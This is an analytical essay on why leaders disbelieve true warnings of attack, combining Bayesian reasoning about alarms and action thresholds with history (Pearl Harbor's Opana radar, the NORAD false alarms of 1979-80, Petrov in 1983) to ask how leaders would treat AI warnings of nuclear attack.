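# Disbelief of True Warnings, and Whether Leaders Would Wrongly Reject AI Warnings of Nuclear Attack

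## Two opposite errors in responding to a warning

Someone warned of a coming harm, such as an air raid, an invasion or a flood, has to decide whether to believe the warning, usually before anyone can check it. They can make two opposite errors, acting on a false warning or dismissing a true one. Stalin in June 1941, American officers in Hawaii that December, Israeli military intelligence in 1973 and many European officials in early 2022 all made the second error. They had reports pointing to an attack but did not believe it would come, and it did.

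Armed forces now get some of their assessments from artificial intelligence. A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker assessments or recommendations to accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that US Central Command reportedly used one, the Maven Smart System, to speed up its targeting in the war against Iran. The paper also lists nuclear command and control among the areas where militaries are introducing algorithms. If such a system one day reported that nuclear missiles were on their way, a leader might trust it too much or too little. Official concern has been almost entirely about too much trust.

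### The four outcomes

A warning is true if the event it warns of is coming, even if the evidence for it looks weak. Otherwise, it is a false alarm. The recipient can believe or disbelieve either one.

| | Recipient believes it | Recipient disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **The event is coming** | Heeded true warning | Disbelieved true warning |
| **The event is not coming** | Believed false alarm | Disbelieved false alarm |

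In the summer of 1940, British commanders routinely heeded true warnings, sending up fighters on the basis of radar plots. The standard example of a disbelieved true warning came the next year, when the radar station at Opana in Hawaii detected the approaching Japanese aircraft and an officer took them for American bombers. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite system falsely showed American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved the alarm and told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes believed a false alarm in July 1988, when they took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

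Nobody knows at the time whether a warning is true. A leader who decides to take warnings more seriously, without better evidence, will believe more of the true ones but also more of the false ones. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or a better interpretation of it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers have studied the same two errors when the advice comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use an earlier definition of automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. People with this bias monitor the system and the task less closely than they should, given the system's accuracy and the task's importance. In bad cases, they follow the system despite contrary evidence in front of them.

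Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice from a system, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a case of each. In the commission case, the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because a faulty accounting system, much simpler than AI, showed money missing. People trusted the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. The omission case is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was relying on it, did not step in.

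Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that it can occur even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. The term is most useful when limited to advice at least as accurate as the alternative, because overriding a bad algorithm is not an error.

In their experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, the same researchers sorted responses to AI advice into a table much like the one above. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion; the other two cells were correct use and correct rejection. Because they classified responses by outcome, a cadet who rejected right advice for a good reason still counted as averse. The table of warnings has the same limitation, since a leader can reason well from what is known at the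 time and still disbelieve a true warning.

### Why disbelief is only roughly the opposite of automation bias

Disbelief of true warnings can be treated as the opposite of automation bias only when a person rejects a true alarm from a machine.

Most of the famous disbelieved warnings came from people, such as spies, deserters, diplomats and engineers. A leader can suspect that a spy may be working for the other side or that an engineer may be covering himself, and these suspicions have no close parallel with software. Doubts about an AI system tend to have other causes, such as nobody in the room being able to see how it reached its answer. The historical record is therefore only indirect evidence about how leaders would treat a machine's warning, and experiments on algorithms are equally indirect evidence about how leaders such as Stalin treated human sources.

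Omission errors cause a different problem. Suppose software has flagged every incoming aircraft for years, and the operator has stopped looking at the raw radar display. One night the software misses a raid, and bombs fall on an unprepared base. The same thing would have happened if a commander had dismissed a true warning, but here there was no warning, and the cause was too much trust in the software. A campaign to make operators trust their software more would have made this failure more likely.

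The reverse happened on the Vincennes. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favor of their own wrong judgment. So the crew believed a false alarm because they distrusted a machine. The effect of trusting or distrusting a machine depends on whether its output is an alarm or an all-clear. A leader who trusts it too much will act on its false alarms and fail to respond to attacks it doesn't detect, while one who trusts it too little will dismiss its true warnings and may also open fire when it has correctly reported nothing hostile.

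Correcting one bias need not produce the other. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but that the absence of bias does not create aversion, because a person whose trust matches the system's accuracy has neither. The second claim is surely right, but the first seems too strong, because a person can trust a system when it is silent and still distrust its alarms. The Tesla driver in 2016 trusted the car to see obstacles but had also ignored several of its alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. An officer at a warning centre might likewise assume that there is no attack if the system raises no alarm, yet dismiss an alarm as another glitch.

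Some writers address both errors. In *AI bias*, a chapter on law, Poama and Fosch-Villaronga use "bias towards AI" to cover both overtrust and unjustified dismissal. They contrast it with bias in the AI itself, which comes from flawed data or programming.

### Three things that people call ignoring a warning

After a disaster, critics often say that someone ignored the warnings. This can mean that the warnings never arrived, that the recipient did not believe them, or that the recipient believed them but did nothing.

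On the morning of 7 December 1941, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, sent a warning to Hawaii. The army's radio link was not working, so the message went by commercial telegraph and reached the commander there after the attack. The fault lay in communications rather than disbelief, and a more open-minded commander would have fared no better.

Disbelief means judging that the chance a warning is true is too low to justify a response, even without being certain that it is false. A minister disbelieves a warning of invasion, for example, if after putting the chance at one in five, the minister thinks that is too low to justify calling up the reserves.

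Believing a warning without acting on it is different from disbelieving it. A president might be sure that missiles are on their way and still hold fire until the first one lands, because waiting seems the better policy. A government might accept that an attack is coming but lack the troops to meet it. Stronger evidence would not change the response in either case, though it might well have persuaded the minister.

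It can be hard to tell from the archives whether someone disbelieved a warning or believed it and didn't act. Someone who dreads the consequences of responding has a motive to find the warning implausible, and the written record seldom shows whether the dread or the disbelief came first.

### Nuclear warning

Warnings of nuclear attack differ mainly in how much time they leave. Strategic warning is a judgment, days to months ahead, that an enemy is preparing to attack. Analysts base it on signs such as submarines leaving port in unusual numbers or warheads moving out of storage, though each sign usually has a possible innocent explanation. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack that has already begun. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines soon after launch, and ground radars track the warheads later. AI could be used for both, to search satellite images for signs of preparation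 or to judge whether a sensor reading is a missile.

A missile from Russia takes roughly half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take less than half that. Officers must assess the data and then contact the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide, possibly fewer.

In those minutes, the president can choose to launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before its warheads land. The argument for it is that the enemy knows where the silos for land-based missiles are, so missiles left in them may not survive. The argument against it is that nobody can call a missile back, so a president who launches on a false alarm has started a nuclear war.

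A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. The main example is missile submarines on patrol, because an enemy cannot reliably find them. A country that has them can strike back without launching under attack. If its president disbelieved a true tactical warning and the silos were lost, the submarines could still retaliate, as long as someone with the authority to give the order survived. A country whose weapons are all at known sites could lose all of them by making the same mistake. An early launch would not have stopped the warheads already in the air in either case.

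For strategic warning, the two errors have different consequences. A leader who believes such a warning can send more submarines to sea and disperse the bombers, and can reverse both steps if nothing happens. A leader who disbelieves a true warning loses the chance to take these precautions. But the other side may see them as preparation for a first strike, so believing a false alarm is risky here too.

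### Why policy has attended more to overtrust

The United States unveiled the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under paragraph G, the seventh of its ten non-binding measures, states should train personnel to understand what their AI systems can and cannot do, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The Declaration does not mention algorithm aversion, or undertrust by any other name. Steene and Jenks (2023) wrote a commentary with the same title; Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration. They explain that paragraph G primarily requires operators and commanders to make informed judgments about when and how to use a system. They add that the understanding needed for these judgments will also reduce automation bias, which they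 describe as over-trusting the machine and agreeing with it thoughtlessly. They do not discuss undertrust.

The United Nations draft on autonomous weapons has the same gap. A group of governmental experts has been writing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has a line calling on states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but it does not mention aversion. When the experts met again on 2 September 2026, Ukraine wanted to change "should" to "must" in the paragraphs on bias, and Mozambique supported keeping those paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus that week. *Russia and the United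 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the treaty's review conference in November failed to open negotiations on binding rules and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The Declaration and the United Nations draft each give automation bias a single clause, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin overstate its place when they call it a central principle of both. Both documents also call for personnel to understand a system's capabilities as well as its limitations, and someone who knows what a system does well has less reason to reject it unfairly. Steene and Jenks read the Declaration as covering decision-support systems and the fusion of intelligence data, which would include software that warns of an attack. The United Nations draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so it does not cover a system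 that only alerts a president.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in two ways why overtrust gets more attention than the opposite error. The first is that AI systems now often fail by producing plausible but false outputs instead of obviously breaking down, and a trusting user will accept a plausible falsehood. The second is that, in psychological research, people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. The first explanation is a real reason to worry about overtrust, though it depends on how current systems fail and could weaken as they improve. The second helps explain why officials write about one error and not the other, but it is no reason to think that the neglected error does less damage.

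The purpose of the texts probably matters too. The United Nations draft concerns compliance with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians from unlawful attack. A commander who bombs a wedding on a machine's advice may have broken that law, but one who loses an airfield because he dismissed a machine's true warning has not, even if the loss does his country serious harm.

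## When it is reasonable to disbelieve a warning

If a stranger with no knowledge of geology predicts an earthquake for Tuesday, the neighbours are right to ignore him, even if the earthquake comes. Disbelief is a mistake when the warning and everything else the recipient knows make the event probable enough to justify the response under consideration, but the recipient judges it less probable than that.

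### How probable an attack is after an alarm

The first probability depends partly on the base rate, which is how probable the event was before the warning arrived. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how to combine the base rate with the warning. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't, so that a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

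odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the warning occurs when the event is coming than when it is not. For an alarm system, it is the detection rate (the share of attacks that set off the alarm) divided by the false-alarm rate (the share of periods without an attack in which the alarm goes off).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 one-hour periods, or about once in eleven years. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.00001, which is 99,000. Suppose also that in calm times the odds of an attack in any given hour are 1 to 10 million, or roughly one attack every 1,100 years. An alarm raises the odds to 99,000 to 10 million, or about 1 to 101. The chance that an attack is under way is only about 1%, even though the system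 rarely gives a false alarm. Over 10 million hours, it would give about a hundred false alarms and one true one, and an officer could not tell which was which from the alarm alone.

In a crisis, the odds of an attack in any given hour might be 1 to 10,000, or about a 3% chance over two weeks. The same alarm from the same equipment would then raise the odds to 9.9 to 1, a probability of about 91%. An officer in a crisis should therefore believe an alarm that an officer could be right to doubt in a quiet year.

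A second sensor can change these figures a great deal. If it had the same 99% detection rate and should have detected the attack but showed nothing, the odds of an attack would be divided by about 100, and the 91% would fall to 9%. If it also gave an alarm, the 1% in calm times would rise to 99.9%. Both results assume that the two sensors fail independently. Two screens that display the output of one faulty computer count as a single piece of evidence.

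NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reportedly used a cruder rule. An appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already have been positive, so a false alarm from a single sensor could have been enough. NORAD was right to let a crisis count for something, but equal weight may have been too much. In the invented example, the crisis multiplies the odds of attack by 1,000, while the alarm multiplies them by 99,000.

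Nobody knows the real probability of a nuclear attack or the real error rates of warning systems. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that the evidence for such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". Engineers can measure a false-alarm rate in peacetime, but showing with 95% confidence that it is no worse than 1 in 100,000 hours would take about 34 years of data without a single false alarm. They cannot measure the detection rate for real nuclear attacks, because there have been none since missiles came into service.

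This is a particular problem for systems that learn from data. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that missile launches are too rare to train such a system well, so its builders would have to rely on simulations based on intelligence about enemy missiles. A system trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. The paper also warns that a long run of correct "no attack" readings can convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is. Such a record is very weak evidence of accuracy, since in calm times a system with its alarm disconnected would be right in all but one of 10 million hours. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.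 So the likelihood ratio is least certain in a crisis, when an alarm is most likely to be true.

### How probable an attack must be to justify a response

The second probability is the action threshold, above which responding has a lower expected cost than waiting. Let p be the probability of an attack after the warning, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the cost of not responding to a true one. Each cost is the extra harm compared with having made the right choice. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if there is no attack. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

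p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of F to M matters, so each response can have its own scale. Dispersing military aircraft to other airfields on a false alarm wastes fuel and disrupts training, while keeping them in place during a real attack could mean losing the whole fleet. If F is 1 and M is 999, the threshold for dispersing them is 0.1%. For a country with missile submarines at sea, starting a nuclear war by launching missiles on a false alarm would be far worse than holding fire during a real attack and perhaps losing the silos. If F is 99 and M is 1, the threshold for launching is 99%.

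An alarm that leaves a 1% chance of attack therefore justifies dispersing the aircraft but is far from justifying a launch. On these figures, even the crisis alarm, at 91%, does not justify one. A president who responded to it by dispersing the bombers but refusing to launch would have disbelieved the warning only as a reason to launch.

The figures for how bad each mistake would be are invented, like the probabilities, and people who agree about the evidence can disagree about them. A government whose missiles are all in known silos might think losing them unused would be as bad as starting a war by mistake. Its threshold for launching would then be a 50% probability of attack, and the probability after the crisis alarm would be higher than that.

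Together, the two rules imply that a response is worthwhile when the likelihood ratio is greater than F/M divided by the odds of attack before the warning. This is a likelihood ratio test, and *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* recommends one for reducing the risk of attack. In the example, the system's ratio of 99,000 is well above the roughly 10,000 required for dispersing aircraft in calm times, but below the ratios required for launching, which are 990 million in calm times and 990,000 in the crisis.

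In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to Pearl Harbor. They imagined a US Navy analyst in late November 1941 who had stopped picking up radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers. They estimated about an 86% chance that the carriers' target was Manila Bay and less than a 10% chance that it was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. By their estimate, the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only about 2.5% even on 6 December. But they treated an attack on Oahu without timely warning as 100,000 times as bad as an alert, so a tiny chance was enough to justify an alert, and the best decision in their model was to issue one on 2 December.

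The analysis shows how a warning can deserve a response even when it is probably false. It is much weaker as a judgment of the Navy, because its recommendation depends heavily on how much harm is assigned to each outcome. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders had weighed these harms, so they relied on their own sense of history. The commanders knew that sending the fleet to sea would interrupt its training, and they may have considered this more serious than the model assumes.

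A low threshold also means responding mostly to false alarms. In calm times, false alarms would cause about 99 of every 100 dispersals in the example. If crews come to see the alarm as a nuisance, or the other side mistakes the dispersals for preparations to attack, those effects also count toward F and raise the threshold.

Changing the response can also change the threshold. Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, to let the president order a delayed retaliation. The order would stand if the president died or lost contact, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. This would reduce both F and M if the cancellation got through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake a signal on several systems and then disrupt communications, but they think alternative channels would reduce the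 danger.

### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning officers often had to evaluate alarms that turned out not to be attacks. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. None of the threats was an attack. Four times in that period, officers convened a higher-level conference, which could bring in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never convened the highest-level conference, which includes the president.

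One of the four followed a radar error on 3 October 1979, when a falling rocket body caused a false report of a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser. Odom later said he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

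On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for simulating such an attack had somehow fed the live display. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, likewise blamed test data in the operational system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The satellites and radars had detected no launches, and officers called off the alert.

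In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, a Pentagon display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. The cause was a faulty chip that put the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros.

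Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts judged the data false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Each of these observations lowers the likelihood ratio, because it would be rare in a real attack but could easily result from a malfunction. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output.

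Starting the engines was still defensible, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack and crews can switch the engines off again. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent and noted that sending the aircraft on a nuclear mission would have required many further decisions by senior leaders.

The response to the false alarm three days later is harder to defend. NORAD had put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared, and Strategic Air Command started its engines again. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, objects in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that everybody knew by then that the system was generating errors. The false-alarm rate supports his objection. Counting a six-second error on 28 May, the displays had given two false alarms in nine days, or about one every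 100 hours. At that rate, an alarm in calm times in the invented example would mean a roughly 1 in 100,000 chance of attack, far below the threshold for dispersing aircraft. Starting engines is less drastic than dispersal, but the sensors had again detected nothing. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the duty officers' conference had ended.

Podvig also doubts that the officers handled 3 June as well as the senators thought. The officers could see that the sensors showed no attack, yet they gave a screen of random numbers considerable weight and took more than half an hour to end the incident. He thinks a more sophisticated display might have been harder to dismiss. If an AI system had produced the assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached it. An officer trying to confirm a true alarm would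 have the same difficulty.

The officers' success in dismissing false alarms also created a risk that they would dismiss a real one. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data like that of June. An officer who has learned to blame strange numbers on a broken computer will be right nearly every time, but an enemy who knows this could send such numbers before attacking.

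### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Petrov's problem on 26 September 1983 was harder because the false signal came from a satellite, not from a computer later in the warning system. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over an American missile base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov's computer eventually reported five missiles and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that the accompanying siren and flashing red screen could make automation bias worse. A reliability rating would not have given him the probability of an attack unless it accounted for how rare attacks are.

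Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He believed the United States would start a war only with a massive strike, not with five missiles. The satellite system was new. He told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that radar operators had registered no missiles, and that the alert was suspiciously strong and clear, having passed 28 or 29 levels of checks.

The small number of missiles was good evidence against a deliberate first strike, though not against an accidental or unauthorised launch. The system's newness was a good reason to expect more false alarms. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it sounds. Ground radars could detect a missile only once it rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes after a satellite could, so they would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. An attack was also more likely than in an ordinary year, because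 relations with the United States were very tense and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been sure the alarm was false. With a 50% chance of attack and the illustrative figures used above, launching missiles would have been a terrible mistake, but precautions would have been well worth taking. By reporting a malfunction instead of an uncertain alarm, he gave his superiors less reason to take precautions, though he may have feared they would do something worse. It is doubtful that retaliation was almost certain, as the BBC describes it, because Soviet plans at the time were to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching, and several levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the alarm.

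If five missiles had really been on their way, launched by accident, Petrov would have had the same evidence and his reasoning would have been just as good, but people would now remember him as an officer who dismissed a true warning. Whether disbelief is an error depends only on the evidence available at the time and the response proposed, although people who know how events turned out find it hard to judge by that standard.

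## The Opana radar in 1941 and the harmless explanation

Petrov decided that the missiles in his satellite warning did not exist. A recipient can also disbelieve a warning by explaining the signal away, which means accepting that it is real but attributing it to a harmless cause already in mind. The clearest case involving a warning from a machine occurred at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu, where the army's radar gave about 50 minutes' notice of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

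Three of the men involved gave sworn accounts. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, the officer who took the aircraft for American ones, testified to the first official inquiry within three weeks, in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army* (1941). The two privates who had been operating the radar testified later, one in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army* (1944) and the other before Congress in the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr* (1946). Tyler's memory was the freshest, but he also had the most reason to defend his own actions.

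### The morning of 7 December

The radar was an SCR-270, a set carried on trucks. Its screen showed a horizontal line marked in miles, and aircraft appeared as a vertical spike at their distance from the station. A large group usually made a bigger spike than a single aircraft at the same range, but the spike did not show whose aircraft they were.

General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, had ordered the radars to run from 4 to 7 a.m. Lockard and Elliott were still at the screen at 7:02 when a spike appeared at 136 or 137 miles, 3 degrees east of north. It was so big that Lockard suspected a fault. He checked the set, found nothing wrong and concluded that the spike must be a flight of some kind.

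Elliott tried the direct line to the information centre at Fort Shafter, where staff were supposed to plot reports from all the radars on one table. Nobody answered. He then rang the switchboard and reached Private Joseph McDonald, who found Tyler, the only officer there. Lockard gave Tyler the details. Tyler thought for a moment and replied, "Well, don't worry about it." The two privates kept tracking the aircraft until about 7:40, when echoes from the mountains hid them some 20 miles out. Then they left for breakfast and took their record of the plots to show off, because they had never picked up anything so far away.

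The witnesses disagree about several details. Elliott said he had to persuade Lockard to report the flight and to keep the radar running. In an army interview of October 1944, which the Joint Committee printed with Elliott's testimony, Lockard said they had stayed on because the breakfast truck was late. Elliott told Congress that if Lockard had said that, Lockard had lied. Lockard also contradicted himself about which of them made the phone call.

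The disagreement over the time matters more. Elliott thought he called at 7:07 or 7:08 and that Tyler spoke to Lockard two or three minutes later, while Tyler put the conversation at about 7:20. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* puts the call at 7:06, with the aircraft 113 miles away, but at the speed it gives, 180 miles per hour, they would not have been that close until about 7:10. The attack on Wheeler Field, the main fighter base, began at about 7:50, so Tyler had 30 to 40 minutes left when he spoke to Lockard.

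Testimony shows that the privates did mention the flight's size, contrary to a common version of the story. Tyler himself said that the operator had reported "a large number of aircraft", and Lockard said he had told Tyler that the flight looked unusually large. Ohira (2005), in *Medal cites switchboard worker's Dec. 7 efforts*, quotes similar words from McDonald's warning. The privates did not give a number, however. Elliott told Congress that there were probably more than 50 aircraft, but he could not remember making any particular guess at the time.

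### Where the explanation came from

Nobody had told Tyler that American bombers were coming, but he had heard a local radio station on the air while driving to work in the small hours. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend had told him that when the station played Hawaiian music without a break, bombers were flying in from the mainland, using its signal to find the island. Tyler concluded that B-17s were on their way, and twelve were in fact due from California that morning. He also thought that the Navy might have ships nearby, since it kept their movements secret. Elliott, too, thought the aircraft were the Navy's, and the carrier Enterprise was in fact sending some to Oahu. The harmless explanations were harder to doubt because they matched real flights.

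It also mattered that the radar was new and the crews were using it mainly for practice. The sets had reached Hawaii that summer, and the one at Opana had been working there for only about two weeks. Elliott described the morning's work as "more or less of a theoretical problem". This may explain why nobody treated the report as urgent, but it does not explain why Tyler thought the aircraft were friendly.

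Tyler's inexperience did more harm. He was a fighter pilot who had been on duty at the centre only once before, on the previous Wednesday afternoon, and he testified that he did not know what his duties were. Kenneth Bergquist, then a major, had put him on the roster. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist* (1944), Bergquist said he had assumed that officers in difficulty would ring him, but he could not remember telling them to.

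The plotters left for breakfast at seven, leaving Tyler with McDonald at the switchboard. The empty room was probably one of the least important details, though it is the most famous. If the plotters had stayed, they would have marked the flight on the table, but identifying it was not their job. Elliott thought that even a fully staffed centre might have concluded that the flight was the B-17s.

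Identification was the more serious gap. The only way to tell friend from enemy was to ask each service whether it had aircraft in that area. Officers from the Navy and the bomber command were supposed to sit above the table and claim their own flights, and the centre would treat any unclaimed flight as hostile. Neither organisation had assigned anyone. Bergquist had raised the matter at a meeting on 24 November, and he recalled that one general's stock answer was that the officers "couldn't be spared". Left on his own, Tyler reversed the planned procedure and assumed that the unidentified flight was friendly because he could think of a way it might be.

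He also lacked information that would have made an attack seem more likely. At about 6:45 the destroyer USS Ward had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance and reported it by radio. Naval officers were still seeking confirmation when the bombing began, and nobody told the army's information centre. Submarine reports were often mistaken, so this one would not have proved an attack was under way. But a submarine at the harbour entrance and a huge flight from the north, within twenty minutes of each other, were much harder to dismiss as harmless together than separately.

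The other missing information was that war might be imminent. On 27 November the War Department warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment, but told him to limit the message to the minimum number of essential officers. Bergquist said that, as far as he knew, no such warning had reached his level, and a lieutenant on his second shift is unlikely to have known more.

### What a telephone call would have cost

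Given what Tyler knew, American bombers were by far the most likely explanation, but they did not fit the evidence perfectly. Elliott told Congress that B-17s from San Francisco would have come in on about the bearing he saw. The direct route approaches Oahu from the north-east, roughly 50 degrees away, which put the aircraft on the screen about 105 miles off that route. An error of less than three degrees over the 2,400-mile flight would explain that, and Tyler testified that he had thought the bombers were off course. But crews following a radio signal should have been able to correct the error. The number of aircraft was another reason for doubt, though a weak one, because Tyler had no idea how many bombers to expect.

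Suppose Tyler had weighed all this and been 99% sure the aircraft were friendly. Ringing Wheeler Field or Bergquist would have taken a few minutes and perhaps caused some embarrassment at waking a major on a Sunday. If failing to ring during a real attack was even 1,000 times as bad as a needless call, the action threshold for ringing was about 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% chance of attack he still saw. Ordering the guns to fire on the flight would have required a much higher chance of attack, because American bombers really were coming. American gunners did fire on the arriving B-17s after the attack had begun.

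Tyler seems to have thought that any response required believing the planes were hostile. The chairman of the Roberts Commission suggested that Tyler would have contacted someone if he had believed that, and Tyler agreed. Such a belief is a sensible minimum for sounding a general alarm, but it is far too much to require for a telephone call. It was reasonable for Tyler to believe the aircraft were American, but he was wrong to treat that belief as a reason not to check.

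McDonald may have proposed checking. His son, George McDonald, writes that his father asked Tyler whether to recall the plotters or ring Wheeler Field, and that Tyler again told him not to worry. McDonald then considered ringing the airfield himself but feared a court martial for going over an officer's head. This is a family account from long afterwards, and Tyler did not mention the exchange in his testimony. If it is accurate, Tyler turned down an easy precaution.

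A call might not have achieved much. Tyler testified that nothing was ready that morning. The army had parked its aircraft close together to make them easier to guard against sabotage, and the crews did not sleep beside them. In 30 or 40 minutes, some pilots might have taken off and ground crews might have moved some of the aircraft apart. A warning would probably have helped the ships more, because they kept some anti-aircraft crews on duty and sailors could have closed watertight doors and brought up ammunition. But the army would have had to reach the right naval officer quickly, and it had no naval officer in the centre to help.

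Whoever took the call might also have accepted the B-17 explanation. Bergquist was more likely than most to reject it, since he told the Board that he had considered an air attack probable, but he was in bed and admitted that the attack surprised him. A realistic estimate of the call's benefit is therefore the losses that a warning could have prevented, multiplied by the chance that someone would have acted on it. Even a small chance of saving one ship would have justified making the call.

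The plot was still useful after the bombing began, because it showed the direction the aircraft had come from, and so the direction of the Japanese carriers. When a commission member asked Tyler why he had not passed it on, he answered that it had not occurred to him in the confusion. Elliott said that only the men at his own camp asked him that day what he had seen. By then a harmless explanation was no longer believable, so this failure had more to do with poor organisation than with disbelief.

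### What the inquiries concluded

The Roberts Commission's report described Tyler as inexperienced and found that he had assumed the planes were friendly because he had information that American aircraft might be in the area. It charged only Short and Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, with dereliction of duty. At the later Army Board, General Frank remarked that Tyler had been unclear about his own duties, and he pressed Bergquist on why there had been no regular course of instruction. Bergquist replied that he had run a school in October and that he thought Tyler had attended, but was not certain.

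Tyler was "ultimately cleared of wrongdoing", according to Newsday's *Kermit Tyler, pilot who dismissed Pearl Harbor report, dies* (2010), and by 1946 Elliott understood that Tyler had become a lieutenant colonel. Tyler told the commission in 1941 that "perhaps I should have done something". He later thought he had done all he could and did not feel guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kermit A. Tyler dies at 96* (2010).

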